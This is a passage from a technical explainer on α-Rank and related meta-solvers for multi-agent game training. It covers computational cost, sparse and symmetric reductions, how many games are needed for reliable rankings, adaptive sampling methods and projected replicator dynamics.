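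Both new meta-solvers were among the best three after 100 rounds in each of 18 small games, including poker, Liar's Dice and Battleship. The researchers also generated 1,000 random games for each of several sizes, with three to five players and 20 to 100 strategies each. At every size, the new meta-solvers came closer to equilibrium than α-Rank and the other older methods. The older methods typically stopped improving before training had added half of the strategies, while the new ones kept improving.

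These results weaken the case for α-Rank as a general-purpose meta-solver, at least for finding Nash equilibria. They are weaker evidence about how well it serves its original purpose. The payoffs in every random game added up to zero, so the players' interests were mixed only in the sense that two players could gain at a third's expense. As in Muller and colleagues' poker experiments, the oracle wasn't PBR and the researchers didn't measure whether training found the sinks.

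*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021), which introduced JPSRO, also includes α-Rank among the meta-solvers it compares. Other recent work mostly uses α-Rank to rank finished agents. Li and colleagues ranked game-playing algorithms, and Koliou and Vouros ranked styles of cooperation. Newer training loops often return to zero-sum games. For example, *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) adapts PSRO to programs written by language models and illustrates the meta-solver with a linear program for two-player zero-sum games.

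## Can α-Rank be computed when there are many players?

Solving α-Rank's equations is fairly easy once the payoff table is complete, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. Omidshafiei and colleagues claim that α-Rank runs in polynomial time, meaning polynomial in the number of strategy profiles. Ten players with ten strategies each have 100 strategies in total but ten billion profiles.

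### Polynomial in what?

Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *αᵅ-Rank*, objected to calling α-Rank tractable. N players with k strategies each have kᴺ profiles, so α-Rank takes exponential time if the input is a list of the Nk strategies and a simulator that plays them. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. They compared the claim about α-Rank to calling that problem easy because, given a list of every possible route, the shortest can be found in time proportional to the length of the list.

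According to Yang and colleagues, α-Rank's creators replied that the input is the whole payoff table. Researchers also use the size of this table to measure the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium. That problem is PPAD-complete even for two players, whose table has only k² cells. So if both methods start with the same table, α-Rank can be computed in polynomial time, while no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

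The comparison with the travelling salesman is also imperfect because a map contains the information needed to calculate any route's length, while a list of trained agents doesn't include the results of games between them. If a program can get those results only by running the simulator, every method needs exponentially many simulations in some games. Suppose every player earns 0 at every profile except one, where every player earns 1. At infinite α, the populations drift among the tied profiles until they reach the exception, which gets all the weight. Simulating the other profiles gives no information about which one is the exception, so the program may have to try nearly all kᴺ profiles.

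In two-player zero-sum games, though, a Nash equilibrium is easier to compute than α-Rank. With 100 strategies per player, a linear program with about 100 variables finds a Nash equilibrium, while the multi-population version of α-Rank uses a Markov chain with 10,000 states.

### Solving the chain

Most entries of α-Rank's transition matrix are zero, because only one population can change at a time. From any profile, the chain can move to N(k − 1) others or stay where it is, so each row has at most N(k − 1) + 1 non-zero entries. Six players with four strategies each have 4,096 profiles, but only 19 entries in each row can be non-zero, so more than 99.5% of the matrix is zero. The table shows how much memory this saves at eight bytes per entry, ignoring the space needed to record where the entries are.

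| Players | Strategies each | Profiles | Non-zero entries per row | Full matrix | Non-zero entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4,096 | 19 | 134 MB | 0.6 MB |
| 3 | 51 | 132,651 | 151 | 141 GB | 160 MB |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 91 | 800 million TB | 7.3 TB |

Sparsity makes the second case easy to compute on a laptop, but it doesn't reduce the number of rows, so the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of players. Yang and colleagues list how much computation four standard methods need to find the stationary distribution, leaving out constant factors.

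| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Power method | N kᴺ⁺¹ per iteration | N kᴺ⁺¹ |
| PageRank | N kᴺ⁺¹ | N kᴺ⁺¹ |
| Eigenvalue decomposition | k^(ωN), with ω between 2 and 2.376 | N kᴺ⁺¹ |
| Mirror descent | kᴺ⁺¹ log k | N kᴺ⁺¹ |

The power method, the repeated multiplication described earlier, can need a huge number of iterations even in a tiny game. The earlier example of two firms choosing a technology has only four profiles, but with α = 1 and m = 50, the chain takes about 3 × 10²¹ steps to leave the profile where both use Y. Each multiplication advances the chain by one step, so the weights would need about that many multiplications to settle. Solving the equations directly avoids these iterations.

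Finding the sinks takes less computation than finding the weights. Hakim and colleagues prove that the sinks can be found in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. For each player and each combination of the others' strategies, their algorithm sorts the player's strategies by payoff and keeps only the arrow from each strategy to the next best. A chain of the kept arrows can replace any removed one, so the same profiles remain reachable. If there are no ties, each profile then has at most one outgoing arrow per player. With three players who have 51 strategies each, a profile has at most 3 outgoing arrows instead of up to 150.

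Hakim and colleagues also show how to calculate the probability that their random walk, described earlier, ends in each sink. The equations are hard to solve numerically because the walk crosses ties at a rate that approaches zero. Their algorithm finds groups of profiles that the walk can leave only through a tie, and calculates how the walk divides its time within each group. It uses these shares to calculate where the walk goes next, and replaces the group with a single node that has ordinary arrows. It repeats this until no such groups remain, then solves ordinary linear equations. For a graph with E arrows, the running time is at most proportional to about E^(4/3).

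Predicting what learners do within a sink may be harder. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a polynomial-time test for whether a given cycle of profiles is stable under the replicator dynamics. The problem of finding a stable cycle is therefore in NP, but the test doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

### What the table costs

Yang and colleagues estimate the cost of building the matrix, leaving out the cost of obtaining the payoffs. They count 10kᴺN(k − 1) arithmetic operations and assume these run on an Nvidia Tesla K80, a processor that performs up to 5.6 trillion operations per second and cost $0.90 an hour to rent. They conclude that building the matrix for 20 players with 8 strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars.

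The formula actually gives about $72,000, for 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 80,000 hours on one processor. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of players and passes a trillion dollars at 28. Storage is a more serious obstacle than arithmetic. With 20 players, storing one eight-byte score per profile would take about 9 million terabytes.

They also estimate that obtaining the payoffs in Omidshafiei and colleagues' experiments cost $207 million for Go, $352,000 for chess, $4,100 for soccer, $420 for Leduc poker and less than a dollar for Kuhn poker. The Go figure is too high even on their own assumptions, because the 1.9 million processor-days they list would cost $41 million at $0.90 an hour.

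The larger estimates also seem to measure the cost of training the agents rather than the cost of playing them against each other. For Go, Yang and colleagues multiply the cost of AlphaZero by seven, the number of agents. For chess, they multiply it by one, although the table compares 56 agents, all snapshots from a single training run. Omidshafiei and colleagues took the Go win rates from a published table, so ranking those agents required no new games.

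The number of games is a better guide to how much computation is needed. If a PSRO run starts with one policy per player and adds one for each player every round, each player has 51 policies after 50 rounds. With three players, there are 132,651 profiles, which require 13 million games at 100 per profile. That is manageable if the games are fast. Ten players with ten policies each would need a trillion games, which would take 32 years at 1,000 games per second.

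Most of this work comes in the last rounds. Going from nine policies to ten for each of the ten players adds 6.5 billion profiles, almost two thirds of the final table. Simulating fewer games per profile would reduce the work but make the payoff estimates noisier. A faster solver wouldn't help much, because simulation takes far longer than solving the chain. The largest table in Omidshafiei and colleagues' multi-player experiments, for four-player Kuhn poker, had only 256 profiles.

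### Games with a short description

Some games have a short set of rules that determines every payoff, so they don't need a simulator or a table. In a graphical game, for example, each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of a few neighbours. If 50 players have two strategies and three neighbours each, 16 numbers per player describe the whole game, for a total of 800, while the full table would have 2⁵⁰ profiles, about 10¹⁵.

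Yang and colleagues conjecture that finding the profile with the highest α-Rank score is NP-hard when the input is only a list of each player's strategies. They reason that checking whether a given profile ranks first seems to require solving the whole chain. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because a proof would have to show that a fast way of finding the top profile would also quickly solve a problem known to be NP-hard.

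For games with a short description, there is a simple proof. Suppose each person joins one of two teams and earns 1 for every friend on the other team. If someone switches teams, their payoff changes by exactly as much as the total number of friendships between the teams. For the flows between profiles to balance under the fixation formula, a profile with c friendships between the teams must therefore have a weight proportional to

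e^((m−1)αc)

At any α above 0, the top-ranked profile is therefore the one with the most friendships between the teams. Finding it is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

A Nash equilibrium of this game is easy to find. If dissatisfied people switch teams one at a time, each switch adds at least one friendship between the teams, so the process stops after at most as many switches as there are friendships, and nobody then wants to switch. So although α-Rank is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium from a full payoff table, it can be harder to compute when the game has a short description.

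Even deciding whether a profile belongs to a sink can be hard. *The complexity of game dynamics* (Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, 2008) showed that this problem is PSPACE-hard for graphical games and for a game about how networks choose routes on the internet. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, so a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

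*On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria* (Mirrokni and Skopalik, 2009) extended the result to several other kinds of games, including weighted congestion games, where players choose sets of resources, such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends on the total weight of its users. The proof builds a game that simulates a computer with limited memory. One player's strategy represents the computer's internal state, another's its position in memory, and each memory cell has a player whose strategy is the symbol stored there. Further players ensure that any sequence of improving switches carries out the program one step at a time. A particular profile then belongs to a sink if and only if the program runs forever.

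The game needs only a few more players than the computer has memory cells, but the program may run for exponentially many steps before it stops. Mirrokni and Skopalik point out that even approximating a profile's long-run probability is hard, since a good approximation would have to distinguish zero from a positive number. This applies to approximations with a small relative error, but an estimate that may be off by 0.01 could still be feasible because it can treat very small probabilities as zero.

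### Avoiding the full matrix

Yang and colleagues propose a method called αᵅ-Rank that never stores the transition matrix C. It treats finding the stationary distribution as a minimisation problem. For a set of weights x, the imbalance at profile i is the amount by which its weight would change in one step of the chain:

Σⱼ xⱼCⱼᵢ − xᵢ

The stationary distribution is the only set of weights that adds up to 1 and has no imbalance anywhere. αᵅ-Rank therefore searches for weights that minimise the average squared imbalance.

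1. Give every profile the same weight.
2. Pick one profile at random and calculate only the matrix entries that lead into it.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the imbalance at that profile. Penalty terms keep the weights positive and their total close to 1, and these penalties shrink over time.
4. Repeat until the adjustments are small, then divide the weights by their total.

This avoids storing the matrix, but x still has one entry per profile. Yang and colleagues therefore add an oracle in a version called αᵅ-Oracle. It starts with a random sample of each player's strategies and uses αᵅ-Rank to find the top profile among them. Each player then adds the strategy from their full list that best responds to the others' strategies in that profile. The program repeats these steps until no player adds a new strategy. It runs the whole procedure from several random samples and returns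 the best profile it found.

Yang and colleagues measured the speed of αᵅ-Rank on random matrices. At 10,000 by 10,000, it was about 1,000 times faster than OpenSpiel's default implementation and used half the memory. But they say that implementation uses eigenvalue decomposition, which does unnecessary work because α-Rank needs only one eigenvector. An ordinary sparse solver might therefore achieve part of the speedup. They also stopped αᵅ-Rank once the size of its adjustments, measured by the gradient, fell below 0.01. The average weight among 10,000 profiles is only 0.0001, so this threshold may be too loose to rank them correctly. They checked the rankings against published ones on three small games.

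A small imbalance doesn't guarantee accurate weights. For the two firms with α = 1, leaving either matching profile is so unlikely that any split of the weight between them has almost no imbalance. The true distribution puts nearly all the weight on X, but αᵅ-Rank could stop at an even split.

In a highway-driving simulation, five cars could each use one of five driving styles, some rational and some dangerous, giving 3,125 profiles. Over 1,000 random seeds, both versions recovered the expected answer, in which all five cars drive rationally. Yang and colleagues report that they needed about 10,000 times fewer iterations than the power method, and the oracle version was the faster of the two.

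The largest test had 2²⁵ profiles, about 33.6 million. It used the Ising model of magnetism, in which each of 25 particles points up or down and gets a higher payoff for pointing the same way as others. The particles line up at low temperatures but not at high ones. αᵅ-Oracle's top profiles showed the same change with temperature as a standard simulation method from physics.

Yang and colleagues say that this game is far beyond what α-Rank could handle on one machine. However, each row of the matrix has only 26 non-zero entries, so storing all of the matrix's non-zero entries would take about 7 GB, and the test machine had 64 GB of memory. The game is also unusually convenient. A formula gives the payoffs without simulation, and, as in the game with two teams, a single function tracks everyone's gains, so one can compare the scores of any two profiles without using the chain.

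αᵅ-Oracle gives up the full ranking and any guarantee of finding the right profile. Its worst-case cost is still exponential, because the oracle may end up adding every strategy. It can also stop too early. In the earlier game with strategies A, B, C, D and X, the best response to each of the first four is another of those four, so the oracle never adds X unless a random sample already contains it. Yang and colleagues argue that restarting from several samples makes such failures less likely, but leave a proof of convergence to future work.

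### Interchangeable players

Symmetry can shrink the problem much further without any loss of accuracy. If all the players have the same strategies and payoffs, and it doesn't matter who does what, a profile can be replaced by a count of how many players use each strategy. The number of possible counts is

(N + k − 1)! / (N! (k − 1)!)

| Players | Strategies each | Profiles | Distinct counts |
|---|---|---|---|
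| 3 | 51 | 132,651 | 23,426 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,096 | 84 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 92,378 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 888,030 |

A program needs to simulate only one profile for each combination of strategies. In the auction described earlier, three bidders with three strategies have 27 profiles but only 10 combinations.

The Markov chain shrinks in the same way. If n players use σ, the probability that one of them switches to τ in the next step is nρ/(N(k − 1)), where ρ is the usual fixation probability. This probability depends only on the counts, so the counts can serve as the states of a smaller chain. Its stationary distribution gives the total weight of all the profiles with the same counts, and these profiles share that weight equally. For twenty players with eight strategies each, the case that Yang and colleagues priced at a trillion dollars, the smaller chain would have fewer than a million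 states.

The single-population version of α-Rank needs even fewer states, but it applies only to symmetric two-player games. It ranked the 56 chess agents with 56 states, while the multi-population version would have needed 3,136, or 1,596 after merging profiles that differ only in who plays which agent. The smaller chain based on counts gives exactly the multi-population result, but the single-population version can give a different one, as it did for the two friends choosing a concert.

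The reduction is largest when there are many players and few strategies. Merging profiles reduces their number by at most a factor of N! for N players, which is only 6 for three players. Partial symmetry still helps. Suppose ten players with ten strategies each form two groups of five, and players are interchangeable only within their group. Each group then has 2,002 possible counts, which gives about 4 million combinations instead of ten billion profiles.

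α-Rank can still be hard to compute in anonymous games, where each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and how many others choose each strategy. With ten players and ten strategies each, the payoff table shrinks from 100 billion numbers to about 4.9 million. But players may value the same outcome differently, so it still matters who uses which strategy, and the states of the chain can't be merged. Mirrokni and Skopalik proved that deciding whether a profile belongs to a sink is PSPACE-complete for these games too, even though polynomial-time algorithms can find approximate Nash equilibria in them.

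## How reliable is α-Rank when payoffs are estimated from few games?

At infinite α, α-Rank uses only the sign of each payoff difference, so a small error in one payoff can change the whole ranking. When two strategies have nearly equal payoffs, estimates from a few simulated games can easily give the wrong sign.

### One close match

Suppose A beats B in 60% of games, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 51%. The three agents form a cycle, so each gets a score of 1/3 at infinite α. If C happens to win only 49 of 100 simulated games against A, A appears to beat both B and C. The table gives the single-population scores with m = 50.

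| C's measured win rate against A | A, infinite α | B and C, each | A, α = 1 | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.755 | 0.123 |
| 50% | 0.962 | 0.019 | 0.834 | 0.083 |
| 49% | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 |

A finite α makes the change more gradual.

In 100 games between A and C, C wins fewer than A 38% of the time and ties another 8%. It takes about 13,500 games to reduce the probability of a wrong sign to 1%. Larger tables also require more comparisons. Ten agents in a two-player game with separate populations give 900, so we should expect nine wrong arrows even with a 1% error rate. With separate populations, a wrong arrow can also lead out of a true sink, which then loses all its weight to another sink.

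Nash equilibrium weights can jump too. In this example, A's weight rises from 0.48 to 1 when the close result reverses. But relying on the wrong equilibrium would lose a player little, since C beats A only 51% of the time. Tuyls and colleagues proved that this loss is at most 2ε when every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value. α-Rank has no similar guarantee, because an arbitrarily small payoff error can move all the weight.

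### How many games are enough?

In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues proved bounds on the number of games needed. For infinite α, suppose that all payoffs lie between −M and M, and that switching strategies always changes a player's payoff by at least Δ. If every profile gets more than

N = (8M²/Δ²) ln(2|S|K/δ)

games, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |S| is the number of profiles and K the number of players. With this many games, every estimate is probably within Δ/2 of the true payoff, so no difference changes sign.

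For two players with ten agents each, M = 1/2 (win rates measured from 50%) and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 415 games per profile if the smallest gap is 0.2. If the smallest gap is 0.02, the bound rises to about 41,500 games per profile, or 4.1 million across all 100 profiles. The number of profiles has much less effect on the games needed per profile, because it appears only inside the logarithm.

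The bound for finite α doesn't need a minimum gap. It guarantees that every score is within ε of the true one if each profile gets more than

N = 648 M² L² Z² ln(2|S|K/δ) / (ε²g²)

games. L = 2αe^(2αM) limits how quickly the transition probabilities change with the payoffs, and g is the smallest that any non-zero transition probability could be. Z comes from a general theorem about Markov chains and grows faster than exponentially with the number of profiles:

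Z = Σₙ (|S| choose n) n^|S|, for n from 1 to |S| − 1

This bound is far too loose to use. For a game with only four profiles, α = 0.1, m = 50, M = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.1, it requires about 6 × 10¹⁵ games per profile. When Rowland and colleagues simulated noisy results for soccer and poker, about 1,000 games per profile gave reasonably accurate scores. Larger values of α needed more games.

### Playing until each arrow is clear

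The infinite-α bound is also hard to use, because nobody knows the smallest gap before playing. Rowland and colleagues therefore designed ResponseGraphUCB, which selects games to play as sampling proceeds.

1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's strategy.
2. Choose a profile from a pair still on the list, simulate one game, and update its average payoffs.
3. Calculate a confidence interval for each payoff. Remove a pair from the list once the two intervals for the player who switches no longer overlap.
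4. Repeat until the list is empty, then run α-Rank.

The paper tests four rules for choosing which profile to play next. The first picks at random among profiles in unresolved pairs, and the second favours profiles that appear in many such pairs. The third picks the profile with the fewest games so far. The fourth, called "uniform-exhaustive", picks an unresolved pair at random and plays both its profiles until the pair is resolved.

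The simplest confidence interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, extends this far on either side of the average after n games, if payoffs range from a to b:

√((b − a)² ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For games with only wins and losses, Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower, so ResponseGraphUCB resolves pairs sooner. With suitable confidence levels for the individual comparisons, it finds every arrow correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of games it needs grows roughly as 1/Δ², as in the fixed bound, but the user doesn't have to know Δ.

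The method assumes that no two payoffs being compared are exactly equal. If they are, no sampling rule is certain to resolve the comparison. "Relaxed" versions allow a small overlap between the confidence intervals so that sampling can stop, but they lose the guarantee.

In a game between two agents, one of which wins 85% of the time, ResponseGraphUCB needed 244 games with δ = 0.1. When it used the game's symmetry, it needed only 20, because it didn't have to play either agent against itself and each game between the two agents gave information about both seats.

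Rowland and colleagues also tested the method on random two-player games, a soccer payoff table with ten agents, and three-player Kuhn poker with three agents per player. In the random games, which excluded matches too close to even, the relaxed Clopper–Pearson version needed about a tenth as many games as the others and made few errors.

In soccer, the versions without relaxation used their whole budget of 100,000 games without resolving all 900 comparisons. Requiring higher confidence sometimes made the result worse. The uniform-exhaustive rule then used most of the budget on a few close comparisons and left many easier ones unresolved. Poker rankings varied more between runs than soccer rankings. The researchers suggest this is because more of poker's payoff gaps are close to zero.

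### From uncertain payoffs to uncertain scores

If the budget runs out while some payoffs are uncertain, each score can still be given as an interval. Rowland and colleagues look for the lowest and highest scores a profile could have with every payoff inside its confidence interval. At infinite α, the scores depend only on the directions of the arrows between profiles, so finding these bounds means choosing a direction for each uncertain arrow.

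Trying every combination takes too long, since 30 uncertain arrows give about a billion combinations. The researchers instead use each profile's mean return time, which is the average number of steps the chain takes to come back to it. A profile's score is 1 divided by this number. In the three-agent example, A's mean return time is 3 steps if C beats A and 1 step if A beats C. If that result is uncertain, A's score could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and B's and C's from 0 to 1/3.

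Minimising or maximising the return time is a shortest-path problem in which a controller chooses the direction of the arrows at each profile. The choices at the two ends of an arrow must match, and constraints of this kind generally make shortest-path problems NP-hard. But the researchers proved that removing the constraint doesn't change the best value here. If the two choices differ, changing one of them to match the other gives a result at least as good. Standard methods such as linear programming can therefore solve the problem.

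The interval can be wider than necessary, because some combinations of arrows don't correspond to any possible payoff table. It also doesn't show which scores within it are likely. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses a simpler method, the bootstrap, with a variant of α-Rank that uses a different formula for the transitions. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of results from the recorded matches, recalculates the scores each time, and gives the range that covers most of them.

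One could also average the scores over possible payoff tables, as *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) does when players' preferences are uncertain. If C won 51 of 100 games against A and the other two results are certain, averaging over bootstrap samples gives A a score of about 0.64. This average is a reasonable prediction under uncertainty, but it hides that A's score is probably either 1/3 or 1.

### Playing only the games that could change the ranking

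ResponseGraphUCB is designed to determine the direction of every arrow, including those that can't affect the scores. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) gives an example with two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents win every game against the bad ones, and the second good agent beats the first 55% of the time. The second good agent therefore has a score of 1 whatever the results between the bad agents. But ResponseGraphUCB divided its games between the good pair and the bad pair. It could never determine the direction of the arrow between the bad agents because they are exactly even.

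Their method, αIG, chooses games by how much they are expected to reveal about the final ranking. It represents its beliefs about the payoffs with a Gaussian process, a probability model that can also include knowledge of how payoffs are related. Drawing many payoff tables from this model and running α-Rank on each gives a probability P(r) for every ranking r. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

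H = −Σᵣ P(r) ln P(r)

For each match it could play, αIG simulates several results, updates its beliefs after each, and calculates the new entropy. It then plays the match with the lowest average entropy. In the three-agent example, if only the result between A and C is in doubt, αIG would play that match, since the others couldn't change the ranking.

This takes much more computation than ResponseGraphUCB. With four agents, there are 16 payoffs. At 10 imagined results for each payoff and 500 tables per result, choosing one match takes 80,000 α-Rank calculations. To save time, Rashid and colleagues played each chosen match many times before choosing again. The extra computation makes sense if games are slow, and they mention chess matches of about 40 minutes and Dota 2 matches of up to two hours.

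They also tried choosing the match expected to change the beliefs most, measured by Wasserstein distance. This distance accounts for how much two sets of scores differ, whereas entropy treats any two different rankings alike. This method performed about as well and needed less computation.

In the four-agent game, αIG concentrated on the good pair but was only slightly more accurate than ResponseGraphUCB for the same number of games. It was clearly more accurate in the game with three good agents and five bad ones. In that game, the good agents form a cycle in which each wins 55% of its games against the next, and the ten pairings among the bad agents are irrelevant to the ranking. Telling both methods which payoffs were equal increased αIG's advantage.

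The guarantees for αIG are weaker than these results might suggest. Rashid and colleagues proved that the probability of a wrong ranking goes to zero for a version that plans the whole sequence of matches at once, but they ran a version that chooses one match at a time. The proof also assumes that all payoffs differ by at least some minimum amount, which isn't true in either of these test games.

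αIG can in principle handle more players, but the experiments used only two-player games with a single population. For three players with ten agents each, choosing one match with the same settings would take 5 million α-Rank calculations, each on a chain with 1,000 states.

### Filling in games that nobody played

In *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) play a random selection of matches and estimate the payoffs for the rest. They assume that agents with similar skills get similar payoffs against the same opponents, so the payoff matrix has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding.

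For example, suppose payoffs are just differences in skill. If A beats B by 3 points and B beats C by 2, A must beat C by 5. This payoff matrix has rank 2. Rock-Paper-Scissors also has rank 2, so low rank doesn't rule out cycles.

In fact, every zero-sum table for three agents in a symmetric game has rank at most 2, so assuming rank 2 tells us nothing about a missing match between A and C. A fourth agent, D, makes the assumption useful. If M is each agent's win rate minus 50%, rank 2 requires

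M(A, B) M(C, D) − M(A, C) M(B, D) + M(A, D) M(B, C) = 0

so any five results determine the sixth if the number multiplying it isn't zero. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60%, B beats D 70%, C beats D 69%, and D beats A 71%. The formula gives C a 51% win rate against A. But if the measured win rate of C against D is 72% instead of 69%, the formula gives C only 49.5% against A.

| C's measured win rate against D | A | B | C | D |
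|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 72% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

These are the single-population scores at infinite α. A small error in a match that A didn't play, and whose winner was always clear, moves A from third place to first. ResponseGraphUCB would avoid this error by playing A against C directly.

Du and colleagues prove that, for n agents and rank r, the number of matches needed grows with nr log n instead of n². For 1,000 agents and rank 2, nr log n is about 14,000, ignoring constants, while the full table has a million entries. When results are noisy, their bound on the number of games per match includes the same enormous factor Z as the finite-α bound above.

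Some real tables have much higher ranks.

| Game | Agents | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Disc game (a synthetic game with cycles) | 1,000 | 2 |
| Blotto | 1,001 | 50 |
| Kuhn poker | 64 | 64 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 880 | 880 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 888 | 888 |

A full-rank table may still be close to a low-rank one. Du and colleagues approximated the AlphaStar table with rank 32. On selected real games, they used 60–80% fewer entries when the entries were exact. However, a close approximation can reverse the results of near-even matches, and α-Rank at infinite α is most sensitive to those matches.

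Rowland and colleagues had tried a similar idea on the soccer table. It generally worked best when they filled in the log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the win rates. Elo ratings predict results on this log-odds scale. They suggest using ResponseGraphUCB when it's practical to play every profile at least once, and matrix completion when it isn't.

Matrix completion is harder than adaptive sampling to extend to more players. With three players, each player's payoffs form a three-dimensional array instead of a matrix, and even calculating the rank of such an array is NP-hard. In a general-sum game, knowing one player's payoffs also doesn't necessarily tell you the others'. Du and colleagues' results cover only two-player meta-games.

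### Errors that affect training

In PSRO, α-Rank's weights determine what the oracle trains against, so a wrong arrow can affect which policy is added to the table. Suppose the table contains A, B and C from the first example, and the oracle could find either of two new policies, E or F.

| New policy | Beats | PBR score, correct arrows | PBR score if A seems to beat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | B, C | 2/3 | 0 |
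| F | A | 1/3 | 1 |

With the correct arrows, the oracle returns E. With the wrong one, all the weight is on A, so the oracle returns F.

If E is the only policy missing from the table, the error stops training. E scores zero, so even the novelty-bound oracle rejects it. Yet E belongs to the sink of the full game, because it beats B and loses to A. The guarantee of full convergence therefore depends on accurate payoffs as well as an exact oracle.

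More games in later rounds don't necessarily correct the error, because the standard loop simulates only new profiles and keeps its old estimates. With 10 games per payoff, as in some of Muller and colleagues' soccer training, an agent that truly wins 60% of the time fails to win a majority of its 10 games in 37% of cases. Rashid and colleagues note that Muller and colleagues didn't choose their games adaptively, and suggest αIG and ResponseGraphUCB as natural additions. Training would benefit most from rechecking the arrows that determine where the weight goes before starting a compute-intensive oracle run.

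### Choosing evaluations in 2026

Recent work on choosing which evaluations to run mostly uses ratings instead of α-Rank. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) let each method choose agents and tasks one comparison at a time, and measured how quickly its ranking approached a reference order. Elo was consistently reliable. On data from 57 Atari games, Soft Condorcet Optimization was the most accurate, while a method based on Nash equilibria did poorly because it concentrated on unrepresentative tasks. They didn't test α-Rank, and a single reference order can't represent cycles.

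Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a scheduler for language models playing ten games on Kaggle's Game Arena. Like ResponseGraphUCB, it stops playing a pair when the better agent is clear. But it judges this from ratings fitted to all the results in a game, using the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the same kind of prediction as Elo. Its confidence in the order of models i and j is

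q = Φ(|θᵢ − θⱼ| / √V)

where θ is a model's rating, V is the estimated variance of the difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each pair keeps its full target number of games until q passes 0.95, and the target then falls towards zero. The scheduler saved 61.7% of the games.

These savings depend on assuming there are no cycles. In the three-agent example, if every pair plays equally often, A wins 54.5% of its games overall and C wins 45.5%. The fitted ratings therefore put A above C, and with enough games the uncertainty in that order becomes so small that the scheduler stops scheduling the pair. There could then be too few games between them to show that C beats A, and α-Rank can't find the cycle without that result.

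Even large evaluations can leave close results uncertain. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), on agents for a card game, reports both Bradley–Terry ratings and a match record, which can rank agents differently. The match record, like α-Rank at infinite α, counts a 52–48 win the same as a 70–30 win. Each playoff pair plays 2,000 games, but if two agents were evenly matched, one of them would still win at least 52% of the games about 7% of the time. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't establish which of two agents is better.

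The problem gets worse with more players. When Li and colleagues ranked 16 game-playing algorithms at infinite α, they aimed for about 17,100 games in each environment. A four-player environment such as Hearts has 65,536 ordered profiles, which they reduced to 3,876 combinations by ignoring who sits where. That leaves about four games per combination, so many of the arrows for such an environment could easily be wrong. Combining rankings from many environments averages out some of these errors, but the ranking within a single four-player environment is much less reliable.

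## How do the alternatives to α-Rank work in general-sum training?

PSRO can train against any distribution over the policies in its table. For games with many players or shared interests, the main alternatives to α-Rank either simulate populations that learn together or use a mediator that recommends a policy to each player.

These methods can give very different answers even in a small game. In an example from *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, two drivers reach a junction, and each can go or wait. Suppose a driver who goes alone gains 1, each driver loses 10 if they crash, and a driver who waits gets nothing.

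| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The response graph is the same as in Chicken, with "go" replacing "dare". In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver goes and the other waits. In the third, each driver independently goes with probability 1/11. Going then earns 1 × 10/11 − 10 × 1/11 = 0 on average, the same as waiting.

### Projected replicator dynamics

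Projected replicator dynamics (PRD), the approximate Nash solver from the poker experiments, applies the replicator equation to each player's weights. It also keeps every weight at or above γ/(|Sᵏ| + 1), where |Sᵏ| is the number of policies player k has. With nine policies and γ = 0.1, for example, each policy has a weight of at least 1%.

The weights may keep circling, so the program usually averages them over the simulation. Muller and colleagues started from equal weights, ran 50,000 steps of size 0.001, and averaged the weights over the whole run.

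At the junction, two drivers who start with equal weights face identical payoffs, so in exact arithmetic their weights stay equal. They approach the equilibrium in which each goes with probability 1/11. At that equilibrium, both drivers wait in 83% of games, and they crash in one game out of 121 on average.

This equilibrium is unstable. If an error in the estimated payoffs makes the drivers differ slightly, the gap between them grows about 2.5-fold per unit of simulated time until one driver goes and the other waits. A run of 50 time units is more than long enough for this to happen, so the result can depend on a chance error and on when the simulation stops.

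Nobody has proved what PRD converges to in general. Its minimum weights may break the link between the replicator dynamics and Nash equilibria. PRD still did well in poker, where α-Rank had a clear lead only in three-player Leduc.

Muller and colleagues also sketch a connection between PRD and α-Rank. In a variant called single-mutation PRD, each player uses at most two policies at a time. Once one policy has nearly all the weight, a randomly chosen policy replaces the other after a random delay. This is much like a mutant appearing in one of α-Rank's uniform populations, except that several players can be changing at once. They left a formal analysis to future work.

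### What a mediator can recommend

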